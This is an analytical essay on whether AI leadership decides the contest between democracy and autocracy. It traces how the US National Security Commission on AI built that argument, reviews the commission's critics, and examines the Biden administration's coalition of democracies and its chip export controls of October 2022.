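In her book *Autocracy 2.0*, the Dartmouth political scientist Jennifer Lind gives a different account of how autocracies and technology fit together. She explained it in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*. In the 1960s the political scientist Samuel Huntington described the king's dilemma, in which a ruler can have growth or political control but not both. Lind argues that China found a compromise. Its leaders allowed universities, private media and some civic groups to operate under supervision, and gave up some growth to keep control. Many scholars had said that an autocracy could not innovate, and she considers China's present position proof that they were wrong.

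If Lind is right, Harari gave AI too much credit. Long before modern face recognition existed, China's leaders had studied how Singapore combined one-party rule with a high-technology economy. Lind's account also implies that control and growth still conflict, because Xi Jinping gives up some growth to keep control.

Lind believes the model is spreading, especially in the Middle East. China promotes it by selling surveillance technology and supporting other autocracies. China's success also spreads the model, because a ruler who admires the country's growth can copy its methods without buying Chinese cameras. This influence is hard to measure, and limits on surveillance exports would do little to stop it.

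### Why leadership is a separate question

The claim that AI helps autocracies repress people has much better support than the claim that it spreads autocracy. Chinese planners wrote in 2017 that they wanted AI to help maintain social stability, the leaked records show police using such systems to choose people for detention, and *AI-tocracy* provides a rough estimate of the effect on protest. On the spread of autocracy, there is good evidence about who buys from China but poor evidence about what the purchases change. In 2022 Feldstein quoted the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who considered rigorous evidence on the effect of Chinese surveillance platforms outside China "thin to nonexistent". The trade study has improved on that evidence but has not shown that imports caused the decline in institutions.

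Even if both claims were proven, the outcome claim would also need an argument about leadership. Repression does not require the world's best AI. The police in Xinjiang relied heavily on simple rules and manual work, and where they needed advanced software, Chinese companies already had it. Yang said in 2022 that Chinese firms had developed the top five algorithms in a US government ranking of face recognition. China would still have these tools if the United States led in other kinds of AI.

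It also would not decide what happens in the countries that import them. Chinese suppliers attract buyers with low prices and cheap loans, and buyers with enough money avoid depending on one country. Saudi Arabia has used Huawei for its safe city projects, Google and Microsoft for cloud computing, Britain's BAE for mass surveillance and Japan's NEC for face recognition cameras. If American firms replaced Huawei there, the government would still be autocratic and would still have good cameras.

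Lind's point about example links leadership to the future of democracy more plausibly, since governments may imitate the most successful country. But they would be responding to China's whole economy, not just its AI, and their own citizens and courts could resist. In 2018, for example, while Huawei was advising Kenya's government on its technology plans, Kenyan bloggers went to court and won the suspension of a new law against publishing false news.

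## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

The NSCAI tried to supply the missing argument about leadership in its final report of 1 March 2021, which used evidence about surveillance to argue that the United States had to stay ahead of China in AI for the sake of democracy as well as its own security. Congress had not asked for this argument. The commission developed it over two years, and its slides, memos and drafts show roughly when each part appeared.

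### The mandate and the fifteen members

President Trump signed the commission into law on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence policy act. The American Institute of Physics named Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats, as the key lawmaker behind the commission. The act set aside $10 million for the commission's work, according to *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission* (Edwards, 2018).

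Congress told the commission to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its national security and defence needs. The topics Congress listed included competitiveness, research funding, the workforce, ethics, the risks of military use and trends in international cooperation, but not political systems. CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018) identified competition with China as one of the concerns behind the law. The commission's job therefore included power and rivalry from the start, and the commissioners and their staff later added regime type.

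The chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees chose twelve of the commissioners. The secretary of defense chose two, and the secretary of commerce chose one.

| Commissioner | Position |
|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Former chief executive of Google; adviser to Alphabet until 2020 |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy secretary of defense; consultant |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle |
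| Steve Chien | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| Mignon Clyburn | Former federal communications regulator; consultant |
| Chris Darby | In-Q-Tel, a venture fund for the intelligence agencies |
| Kenneth Ford | Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft |
| Andrew Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services |
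| Gilman Louie | Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm |
| William Mark | SRI International, a research institute |
| Jason Matheny | CSET, which he founded after running an intelligence research agency |
| Katharina McFarland | Former Pentagon acquisition official |
| Andrew Moore | Google Cloud |

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sold cloud computing, and all had considered bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. No commissioner came from a human rights or civil liberties group, and none was mainly a scholar of China or of how democracies break down. The commission depended on its staff and outside research for those subjects.

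### The slides of May 2019

In May 2019, two months after it started work, the commission received a long presentation on Chinese technology companies, *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (NSCAI, 2019). It is public because the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington campaign group, sued for the commission's records. EPIC published the slides in April 2020 and drew attention to two claims in them, that mass surveillance was "a killer application" for deep learning and that "streets carpeted with cameras" made good infrastructure for smart cities (EPIC, 2020).

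A killer application is a use so valuable that it sells the technology behind it. The slide described how a market had grown. Chinese start-ups such as SenseTime and Yitu earned most of their early revenue from government security contracts, which covered the high fixed cost of developing face recognition. The companies could then sell it cheaply for other purposes, such as controlling entry to office buildings. *AI-tocracy* later found evidence for much the same process. The slides also covered dangers, including how China's social credit system could become "draconian".

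Most of the presentation was about business. It divided the life of a technology into creation, adoption and iteration, and argued that Americans still led in creation while China adopted new products faster. Its main example was digital payments, which PayPal had pioneered. In 2018, Chinese payment apps handled $12.8 trillion, compared with PayPal's $578 billion. The presentation attributed China's faster adoption to its huge market, government support and the lack of older systems such as credit cards. Of these, only government support has much to do with the political system, and democracies can also support industries.

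A slide on exports put more weight on regime type. It repeated the Malaysian and Zimbabwean cases that Wright and Freedom House had used, then predicted that a clear lead in AI would widen China's influence in a world increasingly drawn to the "pragmatic authoritarianism" of China and Singapore. That prediction comes close to the outcome claim, but the next slide said it was too soon to tell, because most of the best research was still done in the West and many well-funded, centrally planned projects had failed.

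In May 2019 the commission also saw slides on two subjects that had less influence later. One slide argued for American cooperation with China on AI, on matters from data privacy to autonomous weapons. It quoted Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, complaining that the United States and China had no way of discussing AI. Other slides corrected Western reports about social credit in China. They noted that officials, not an algorithm, chose whom to put on the court blacklist, and that local experiments in scoring citizens had so far had little effect.

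Some of the slides appear to have come from Google. One is about what "we" should do if China demanded that the company share its TPUs, Google's AI chips. Another is a warning that people in India were using a payment app for tasks that would "never touch Google". The commission had few China experts, so it had reason to borrow a company's research. But that research was about threats to Google's business, which are not always threats to the United States.

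### From the interim report to the draft

The commission took a harder line six months later. Schmidt and Work wrote in their opening message to NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) that China had used AI "to advance an autocratic agenda" and to violate human rights, and that other authoritarian regimes would be quick to copy it. Fortune (2019) reported that the document mentioned China more than 50 times.

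The commissioners described a future they wanted, in which AI made people healthier and freer, and one they feared, in which it strengthened authoritarian rule and suppressed dissent. They saw signs of the future they feared in China's surveillance and in the armed robots Russia had used in Syria, and they looked to American values for the one they wanted. They were contrasting ways of using AI, but they had already assigned each way to particular countries.

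The NSCAI dropped the corrections about social credit. It now wrote that China aspired to blacklist people based on whom they contacted, where they travelled, what they bought and how they used their phones. The slides in May had presented such tracking as one way the system might develop. The word "aspires" meant the later statement was not plainly false, but few readers would have guessed how little the existing blacklist resembled this description.

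In other respects the interim report was cautious. The commissioners noted that at least 74 countries besides China used AI surveillance, many of them liberal democracies. They called the ties between American and Chinese researchers a hard problem and said that any restrictions should be narrow and linked to specific threats. In FedScoop's *China’s lead on some aspects of AI doesn’t mean it’s ahead ‘overall’*, Schmidt said that China was ahead in face recognition and financial technology but that the West, particularly the United States, still led in invention. Work said the aim was to win "regardless of who the competitor is", an aim that did not depend on the competitor being an autocracy.

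The commission also focused on narrower systems that already existed or were close, rather than on AGI. Its version of the power claim was therefore about economic growth and military advantage built up over years, and it did not suggest that one laboratory might suddenly gain a decisive strategic advantage. It warned that some countries might lower their safety standards and use AI before it was ready, but it also called the faster adoption of safe, reliable military AI an "ethical imperative". The two positions are compatible if testing can keep up, but competition tempts governments to test less.

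During 2020 the commission sent Congress a memo of recommendations each quarter, because its members thought AI was moving too fast to wait for a final report. The first memo proposed doubling civilian research funding and testing a national resource to give academics computing power and data. The second proposed a digital service academy and a reserve corps of technologists. In September, Schmidt, Work and colleagues told a House subcommittee in their *Joint Written Testimony* (2020) that the commission had already made more than 80 recommendations. Congress wrote several of them into the defence act that it passed over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021, including a task force to plan the research resource.

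The September testimony put more emphasis on regime type. Schmidt and colleagues described a competition in "military economic and ideological arenas" and said that AI also mattered to the struggle between authoritarian and democratic government. In October, the opening letter of NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) described a technology competition that combined economic competitiveness, great-power rivalry and "a fierce contest between authoritarianism and democracy".

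Many of the recommendations behind that letter were far more mundane. The 66 included $5 million to train the Army's data scientists and support for a naval community college that would enrol 40,000 people. A government could want both whatever it thought of China's political system. The letter was meant to persuade Congress to act, and describing a contest over democracy made the case seem more urgent than describing a shortage of trained staff would have.

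NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, published in January 2021, already contains the sentence about an "enduring contest" between political systems. The 2019 slides had left open how far the Chinese government could force its technology companies to act for it abroad. In the draft, the commission answered that Chinese law made it "all but impossible" for a company to keep its data from the authorities.

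The commissioners became slightly more alarmed about China between the draft and the final report. In the draft's introduction, they called China an AI peer in "some areas of research and applications". In the final report, they changed this to "many areas", as quoted in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*.

### The argument of March 2021

The argument of the final report has five steps:

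1. AI will give great power to the countries and companies that use it well.
2. China could take the lead from the United States within a decade.
3. Technology has no ideology, but people design and use it according to their own values.
4. Autocracies will use AI to control their people and will export the means of doing so.
5. The United States must therefore stay ahead in AI and lead a coalition of democracies.

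NSCAI's *Final Report* supported the claim about power by pointing out that a machine that can perceive and act faster than a person is useful in almost any field. It also said that advances in AI build on one another and give "significant first-mover advantages". This fits poorly with the commissioners' view in the draft that AI tools were spreading "broadly and rapidly" and that putting them to use was slow, difficult work. If rivals can soon get the same tools, a country gains less from inventing them first and more from using them well, which is close to Ding's view. The commission wanted the United States to do both, but it never worked out how much an early lead would be worth.

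The commissioners wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to take the lead in AI in the next decade if current trends continued. They based this forecast largely on growth. In 2019 they had reported that China's total research spending rose thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015, and that by 2025 Chinese authors would probably write more of the most-cited one percent of AI papers than American authors.

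Some of the evidence was weaker than it looked. The draft's statement that China was already a peer in some areas cites an article by Schmidt himself and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. The ten-year forecast cites the news company Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which ranked the United States first at the time. The commission also never settled what it meant by leading. Schmidt distinguished invention from adoption, and if the United States stayed ahead in invention while China moved ahead in adoption, both supporters and critics of the forecast could claim to be right.

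The commission said that technology "does not possess an ideology", while Harari thought AI itself favoured central control. The evidence supports the commission to the extent that police can use the same cameras to find a stolen car or a dissident. But the statement makes the rest of its argument harder to defend. If what matters is how governments use the equipment, Chinese exports spread autocracy only if the equipment's design changes how buyers govern, and the commission had little evidence that it does.

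The commission's claims about repression were better supported. It cited China's surveillance of the Uighurs as a preview of how authoritarian regimes would track people and stifle dissent. It was more cautious about exports of surveillance systems, writing only that their circulation "creates the prospect" of more authoritarian government.

The NSCAI qualified this further in a passage that readers who quote the "enduring contest" tend to leave out. Citing Feldstein's index, it noted that over half of the world's advanced democracies used AI surveillance, and the commissioners thought such systems could be compatible with the rule of law. But they warned that in countries already drifting away from liberal government, digital tools could "tip the scales" towards further backsliding. By this account, some of the danger is unrelated to Chinese leadership in AI, because a government can weaken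 democracy with equipment from any country, including the United States.

### Where a rivalry of states becomes a rivalry of systems

The commission needed to explain why Chinese leadership in AI would be bad for democracy as well as for the United States. Its most direct attempt is a passage on digital platforms, the companies that run search engines, social media and online shops. A platform with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms and attracts still more users, until a few companies dominate. If those companies were Chinese, the commission argued, China could gather data on people abroad and extend parts of its domestic "system of control" to other countries. China would also have more power to coerce those countries and to spread propaganda. The commission thus treats competition between companies for customers as competition between states, and ultimately between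 political systems.

This argument is better than a general appeal to values because it describes how the harm would happen. A government that can influence what hundreds of millions of foreigners watch has a way to affect their politics. TikTok was a reasonable example because it was already the world's most fashionable video app in 2019, when the slides included the question of who would decide what it showed if a Chinese company ran it.

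But the argument is about who owns popular platforms, not who leads in AI. A country can allow or ban a Chinese app however good its own AI laboratories are. The argument also does little to explain the danger from surveillance cameras, which governments buy for their own use and which don't need millions of users to work.

The commission mixed the two kinds of rivalry again in its chapter on allies. In NSCAI's *A Favorable International Technology Order*, it divided the "authoritarian challenge" into five parts:

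- competition with American and other Western technology firms for world markets
- China's leverage over countries that depend on its technology
- easier repression in states that are already authoritarian
- democratic backsliding in states whose governments misuse digital tools
- a loss of unity among democratic allies

Competition for markets would hurt American firms just as much if the competitor were a democracy. Depending on any powerful foreign supplier for equipment is risky, though more so when courts in the supplier's country cannot restrain its government. Only the items on repression and backsliding are directly about political systems, but grouping all the items under one heading made lost sales look like a threat to freedom too.

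In the draft, the commissioners expected surveillance tools to reach "most or all governments" soon, after which states would differ less in the quality of their technology than in their rules for using it. If so, the case for leadership is further weakened, because an American lead would not keep the tools from autocrats. A lead could still help less directly, by giving the United States more influence over technical standards and more products to offer as alternatives. But the commissioners admitted that the United States had limited ability to change how other countries govern themselves.

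In its final report, the commission said that the United States had to act to "safeguard the future of democracy". The phrase implies that a great deal depends on AI, but not that AI will decide whether democracy or autocracy prevails, and the commission did not make that claim outright.

### What the commission wanted done

The main proposals rest on different parts of the argument, and several do not need the framing at all.

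| Proposal | Sum, date or target | Claims behind it |
|---|---|---|
| More civilian AI research | $32 billion a year by 2026 | Power |
| Armed forces ready to use AI | By 2025 | Power, rivalry |
| Lead in advanced chips | At least two generations ahead of China | Power, rivalry |
| Export controls on chip-making equipment | Together with allies | Power, rivalry |
| Emerging Technology Coalition | To start by coordinating seven policy areas | Rivalry, repression, spread |
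| International Digital Democracy Initiative | Part of the coalition | Repression, spread |
| Oversight of AI use at home | New task force | Repression |

The commission's most ambitious proposal was to double civilian spending on AI research every year, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. For comparison, FedScoop put Trump's request for AI research in 2020 at about $850 million. The money would go to computing power, shared data, new research institutes and a National Technology Foundation. The commission also called for a council on technological competitiveness led by the vice president, and for easier visas and green cards for skilled immigrants.

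The commission worried that the United States relied almost entirely on foreign factories for the most advanced chips. It wanted public money to rebuild production at home, and export controls to stop China from buying the machines it would need to catch up. The United States could not block these sales alone, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the essential machines. Both countries are democracies, so the allies the commission needed for chips happened to fit a coalition based on regime type, though the controls themselves required only that the machines be hard to replace and that their makers cooperate. The Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022 tested a broader version of this idea.

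The proposed Emerging Technology Coalition comes more directly from the framing. Its members would be "like-minded" countries, a term the commission left vague, and the coalition could be part of a larger summit of democracies. Members would work together on technical standards, research, data sharing, training and export controls, and would oppose censorship and abusive surveillance. A Multilateral AI Research Institute in the United States would bring their scientists together.

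Within the coalition, the International Digital Democracy Initiative would help other countries pay for technology that respected privacy and human rights. The NSCAI cited a forecast that the world would need $8.9 trillion of investment in telecommunications over about 20 years and was on course to fall $1 trillion short. Many buyers chose Chinese equipment for its price, so an affordable alternative was more likely to change their minds than criticism of Chinese politics. Even if the spread claim were false, the initiative would have helped poorer countries gain networks. But a repressive government could accept the money and use the new equipment to monitor its critics, and the commission's main protection against this was a set of shared values and norms.

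Treating AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy gave the commission more reason to propose limits on American agencies than a concern with power alone would have. If the important difference between democracies and autocracies is how they use AI, a democracy has to show that it uses AI differently. In the chapter 8 summary of *The Final Report*, NSCAI said the United States must remain a "beacon of democratic values" as techno-authoritarian government gained ground abroad. It recommended more public information about government AI, tools for auditing it, stronger oversight, and a way for people to challenge decisions that harm them.

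The plan kept a smaller role for cooperation with China. The commission advised against cutting research ties that benefited the United States. It also wanted talks with rivals about how AI might escalate a crisis, and asked the United States to seek a promise from China and Russia that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

### Critics and replies

In April 2020, EPIC objected that the commission had held more than 200 secret meetings with technology companies, defence contractors and others. In court, the government first argued that the commission was not an agency and so did not have to release its records. After losing on that point, it argued that the commission, as an agency, could not also be an advisory committee, which would have to hold open meetings. In June 2020 the judge ruled that it was both.

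The commission had some justification for meeting privately, since part of its work involved classified information, and it did publish its memos and a list of organisations it had consulted. But the law allows advisory committees to close a meeting when they discuss secret matters. The commission was about to recommend openness as the democratic way to use AI, and it should not have needed a lawsuit to open its meetings to the public. Its later plenary meetings were public.

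The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a group that rates countries on their AI policies, took up the commission's language about democratic values. In a letter on the draft, CAIDP praised the plan for a digital democracy initiative but complained that the public had been given too little say. It was disappointed that the commission condemned China's surveillance of the Uighurs without proposing any ban on face surveillance in the United States. It also pointed out that the United States was the only democracy without a comprehensive federal privacy law, and that the commission had not checked whether the country was following the OECD principles it had already endorsed. CAIDP's founder, Marc Rotenberg, had led EPIC when it sued the commission, so the two groups' criticisms were not wholly independent.

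The commission could answer, as many democracies do, that face recognition has legitimate uses and that oversight is a better way to control it than a ban. But that oversight has to be effective, and the commission left much of the work to a future task force. If democracies are supposed to differ from autocracies in their rules for using AI, weak domestic rules make that argument less convincing to other countries.

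CAIDP also asked the commission to reconsider its opposition to a ban on autonomous weapons, but the commissioners kept their position. They wrote in the final report that a global ban was neither feasible nor in American interests, and that properly tested weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human authorised their use. That is a serious argument, but it is about military effectiveness and trust between enemies. Democracies disagreed with one another about a ban, so treating AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy does not help much in deciding whether to have one.

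The peace and security scholar Michael Klare made the broadest attack in an article for The Nation. He compared the commission's warnings about China with Cold War claims that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and missiles. If Congress adopted the whole plan, he wrote, leading universities would become outposts of the Pentagon and Chinese scholars would face systematic discrimination. He thought the commission wanted the United States "to become more like China" by drawing private companies into military work.

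Klare overstated some of this. The $32 billion a year was for civilian research, the commission wanted more skilled immigrants, and the proposed digital academy would train civilians. Democracies have often paid for research and recruited experts without becoming autocratic, as the United States did after Sputnik. But Klare was right that the commissioners wanted the state to play a larger part, since they wrote in the draft that leaving innovation entirely to companies and universities was "not a winning strategy" against China. His concern about Chinese scholars was also reasonable, because the commission recommended stricter visa checks while the Justice Department's China Initiative was already producing failed cases against scientists.

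The Nation article also questioned whether AI would decide future wars. The commission treated the question as nearly settled, though it had little direct evidence from combat. In the draft, it cited Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions (which circle until they find a target) against Armenia in 2020. Neither Turkey nor Israel led the world in AI, so the example shows that new weapons can matter, but not that the leader in AI will win.

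Executives from four of the largest cloud companies had helped write a plan to spend far more public money on computing, and the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, was concerned with who would benefit. The proposed national research resource was supposed to help academics keep up with these companies. In October 2021, AI Now and another research group, Data & Society, told the government that the resource would probably rent its computing power from the same few companies, which would make academics more dependent on them.

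The commission could fairly reply that universities lacked the computing power for advanced research, as Schmidt and colleagues had told Congress, that public laboratories could run some of the machines, and that it would have been hard to advise the government on AI without people who built it. But the conflict of interest was more than theoretical. CNBC later reported that Schmidt and funds he had backed invested in dozens of AI companies while he chaired the commission, though it found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. Commissioners who sold cloud computing could sincerely believe that democracy needed more of it, and readers had no easy way to tell how much their business interests had shaped that belief.

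The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then founded and funded a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue the commission's work. The commission's executive director led the new organisation.

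## The Biden administration's coalition of democracies and the 2022 chip controls

*Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020), a Foreign Affairs article by Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine, listed twelve democracies with strong technology industries and proposed that they form a group called the T-12. Cohen ran Jigsaw, a Google unit concerned with threats to open societies, and Fontaine was chief executive of CNAS. The article appeared five months before the NSCAI called for a coalition of like-minded countries and three months before the Biden administration took office. The administration shared much of Cohen and Fontaine's reasoning but never founded the T-12.

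### A club of twelve

The founding members were to be the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, India and Israel. Cohen and Fontaine wrote that China had overtaken the United States in face and voice recognition, 5G mobile networks, digital payments, quantum communications and commercial drones, and that leaders in countries such as Cuba, Iran and Venezuela were following its example. The United States still had some advantage in AI and chips, but they thought China had done better at forming a strategy for using such technologies. In their view, democracies had a long history of working together that autocracies lacked.

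According to the article, the United States was ahead in AI while other autocrats were already copying China, so the American lead had not stopped them. The article is therefore a better argument for cooperation among democracies than for the idea that AI leadership will decide which system prevails.

Fontaine described such a group's tasks when his own think tank launched a similar plan, as recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Common Code* (2020). Members would share information, rearrange their supply chains, agree on how governments should and should not use new technology, and coordinate export controls. More ambitiously, they might do research together. Heath's *Russia is winning the Arctic long game* (December 2020) reported Fontaine's view that "probably" only a club could now contain or outpace China's technological ambitions.

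At the launch, Fontaine also said critics would likely object that there were already enough international groups, that democracies disagreed about privacy and free speech, and that an openly democratic club might provoke autocracies. He replied that the stakes were too high to wait, which is a reason to act but doesn't answer any of the objections.

Choosing the members was difficult too. Unlike Cohen and Fontaine's list of twelve, the think tank's plan, which Schmidt's philanthropy helped pay for, left out India, Israel, Finland and Sweden and included Italy, the Netherlands and the European Union (CNAS 2020). Including the Netherlands mattered for chips because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Neither list included Taiwan, where most of those chips are made.

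Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, told the CNAS audience that she would build a coalition around democratic rules for technology, rather than technological strength, the think tank's starting point. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, objected in *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?* that a small club would exclude "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, which could help or hinder China's rise in their regions. If Chinese technology does spread autocracy, an alternative would matter most in these countries.

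### Biden's version of the contest

Biden took up the contest between democracy and autocracy within a month of his inauguration. In *Remarks by President Biden at the 2021 Virtual Munich Security Conference*, Biden (2021) described a debate over whether autocracy was the best way to meet challenges such as the pandemic and the "fourth industrial revolution", meaning the spread of AI and related technologies. He said democracy was essential to meeting them. He wanted democracies to shape the norms for AI and biotechnology so that these technologies would be used "to lift people up", not to pin them down. But he also said the contest was "not about pitting East against West" and warned against a return to the rigid blocs of the Cold War.

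At his first news conference, in March 2021, Biden spoke of "a battle between the utility of democracies in the twenty-first century and autocracies", as quoted in The Bulwark's *Biden*. He promised to raise research spending from 0.7 to nearly 2 percent of GDP and said the future lay in who could "own the future as it relates to technology", according to Nextgov's *Biden Commits to Investing ‘Closer to 2%’ of GDP in Science Research* (2021). In April he asked Congress for $180 billion for research and development, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Issues Prominent in President Biden's Address to Congress*.

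The NSCAI feared that Chinese leadership in technology would harm democracy, while Biden feared that people would lose faith in democracy if it failed to give them jobs, vaccines and new technology, whoever was ahead. On his account, success with AI would help democracy by example, just as building good roads would. This is more plausible than the claim that AI will settle the contest between democracy and autocracy, but it gives AI no special role. A country could also lead the world in AI and still fail by Biden's standard if few of its citizens benefited.

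His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, tied the contest more closely to AI in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021), a speech to an NSCAI conference that July. Sullivan said that in the first wave of the digital age, people expected the internet to favour democracy, and in the second, authoritarian governments struck back with censorship and surveillance. He wanted a third wave in which technology would "work for, not against, our democracies and our security". He said that China was combining hundreds of millions of cameras with face recognition and trial social credit systems to attempt "algorithmic social control at a national scale".

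Sullivan acknowledged that none of this worked seamlessly. But he expected that, unless democracies responded, surveillance networks would spread around the world and rivals would use their hold on supply chains to coerce others. He was combining the claims about repression, spread and rivalry. A government worried only about power would also have chosen most of his remedies, such as more research, more chip factories and easier immigration for scientists. The American share of the world's chip-making capacity had shrunk by two-thirds from more than 35 percent in 1990.

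He also explained why there would be no single group. The administration preferred a "modular approach", with different partners for different problems, and he said many allies did too. This avoided a dispute over membership and let the United States work on a particular technology with whichever countries mattered for it, democratic or not.

### What the coalition agreed on

The administration's main statements on democracy and technology were fairly mild about AI.

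| Text | Who took part | Words on AI or technology |
|---|---|---|
| First joint statement of the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, September 2021 | United States and EU | Concern about authoritarian governments testing social scoring for "social control at scale" |
| Summit for Democracy, December 2021 | About 110 invited governments | Support for "democracy-affirming and privacy-enhancing technologies" |
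| Declaration for the Future of the Internet, April 2022 | United States and 60 partners | Promise not to develop "social score cards" for domestic control |
| National Security Strategy, October 2022 | United States | Technology is "central to today's geopolitical competition" |

The Trade and Technology Council had ten working groups, on subjects from technical standards to export controls. In their first statement, American and European officials clearly alluded to China in the passage on social scoring, without naming it. That passage depends only on the repression claim, so the two sides could agree on it without agreeing about who should lead in AI. The officials also made a commitment to trustworthy AI that applied to their own governments.

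In *Remarks by President Biden at the Summit for Democracy Opening Session*, Biden (2021) called the erosion of democracy "the defining challenge of our time". He then offered the pandemic relief and infrastructure laws, including money for fast internet connections, as proof that American democracy could still do big things. The summit's technology measures were small. The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway began work on a voluntary code for using export controls to protect human rights, and the United States and Britain announced prizes for methods of analysing data without exposing people's private information.

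The signatories of the Declaration for the Future of the Internet promised to keep the internet open and not to use algorithms for unlawful surveillance, but the declaration was not legally binding. Kenya signed, but India, Brazil and Indonesia did not, so the coalition still lacked several of the states that critics of the T-12 had worried about.

The 2022 National Security Strategy came closest to the full framing of a contest between democracy and autocracy. Bode and colleagues quote its warning about "powers that layer authoritarian governance with a revisionist foreign policy" and its charge that they were using technology and supply chains "for coercion and repression". The word "revisionist" limits the threat to autocracies that want to change the international order. The White House wrote that it would also work with countries that were not democracies but supported that order.

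### The chip controls of 7 October 2022

Five days before the White House published the strategy, the Commerce Department took the administration's most important step on AI. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted the sale to China of the chips used to train advanced AI systems and of the machines needed to make those chips.

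The rule has several parts, which close gaps in one another:

- Exporters need a licence to send China any chip above certain limits on calculating speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI, was above both.
- A licence is also necessary for many less powerful parts if they are going into a Chinese supercomputer, which the bureau defined as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion high-precision calculations a second.
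- American citizens and companies may not help Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, even with equipment that contains nothing American.
- The controls reach many chips made abroad with American technology or software, which stops Chinese firms from simply ordering them from a factory in Taiwan.

The bureau would refuse most applications by default, and it expected to receive 1,700 more a year. The rule also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

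The 2022 rule did not cover model weights, the numbers that an AI system learns in training and needs to run, although some accounts say it did. The software and technical knowledge it restricted were for developing and producing chips and computers. The government first controlled weights in January 2025. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes this as a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights.

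### Military rivalry or regime type

In its explanation of the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave two main grounds, China's military modernisation and its human rights abuses. It wrote far more about the first. According to the bureau, China was using advanced computing to plan operations, guide autonomous systems, jam radar and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. The bureau dealt with surveillance mainly in one sentence, saying that China used AI to monitor and track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". It cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 but did not mention democracy or authoritarian government.

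The treatment of the 28 organisations shows the same emphasis. The 28 included SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek and Dahua, which had all been on the Xinjiang list of October 2019. The bureau explained that it had originally listed sixteen of the 28 for work on supercomputers or for the military, but did not mention Xinjiang. The restriction on help from Americans could not have been about human rights, because the 2018 law the bureau cited for it covers weapons of mass destruction, missiles and foreign military intelligence.

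The chip limits also fit the surveillance argument poorly. Companies may want the fastest chips to train a face recognition system, but police can run one on much weaker hardware, which China could still buy or make. The limits made more sense as a way to slow the training of large AI models and the simulation of nuclear explosions.

Sullivan gave a broader reason three weeks before the rule came out, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had for years been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This went further than the NSCAI, which had asked for a lead of at least two generations. He also argued that export controls could wear down an enemy's army, citing the sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine,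 which he said had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

According to Boston Global Forum's *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), Schmidt's successor to the NSCAI, which had just published a report on where the country had to act by 2025 and 2030 to keep its advantage. SCSP wrote that even a partial American defeat would make the world "a darker place for the United States and democracy". Sullivan mentioned democracy too, but he argued for the American lead on the grounds that so much else depends on chips.

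His reason and the bureau's are compatible, but they would lead to different policies if circumstances changed. If the only concern is military use, the United States could sell chips to a Chinese hospital once it could reliably check where they went, but it should refuse if the aim is the largest possible lead. Under the 2018 export control law, technological leadership is a matter of national security, so the bureau could have openly justified the controls as a way to extend the American lead. Officials may have thought that allies, whose help they needed, would accept an argument about weapons more readily than one about the United States staying ahead.

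The controls targeted China rather than autocracies in general. The new licence requirement for advanced AI chips applied only to China and a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, that faced separate anti-terrorism controls. Saudi Arabia and Vietnam could keep buying the chips. The bureau was also more lenient towards chip factories in China if their owners had headquarters in the United States or in a favoured group of countries. That group included Hungary, Turkey and Singapore, none of which Biden had invited to his summit.

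But regime type still had some influence. The bureau argued that the Chinese government was removing the barriers between civilian companies and the armed forces, so exporters could no longer tell who would end up using their goods. It therefore restricted sales to the whole country, not just to named buyers. Democracies also ask companies, including Google, to work for the military, but a company in a democracy can usually refuse, and journalists and courts can sometimes find out what it has sold. This is a practical reason to trust a Japanese buyer's promise more than a Chinese buyer's, though it would matter much less if China were not a military rival.

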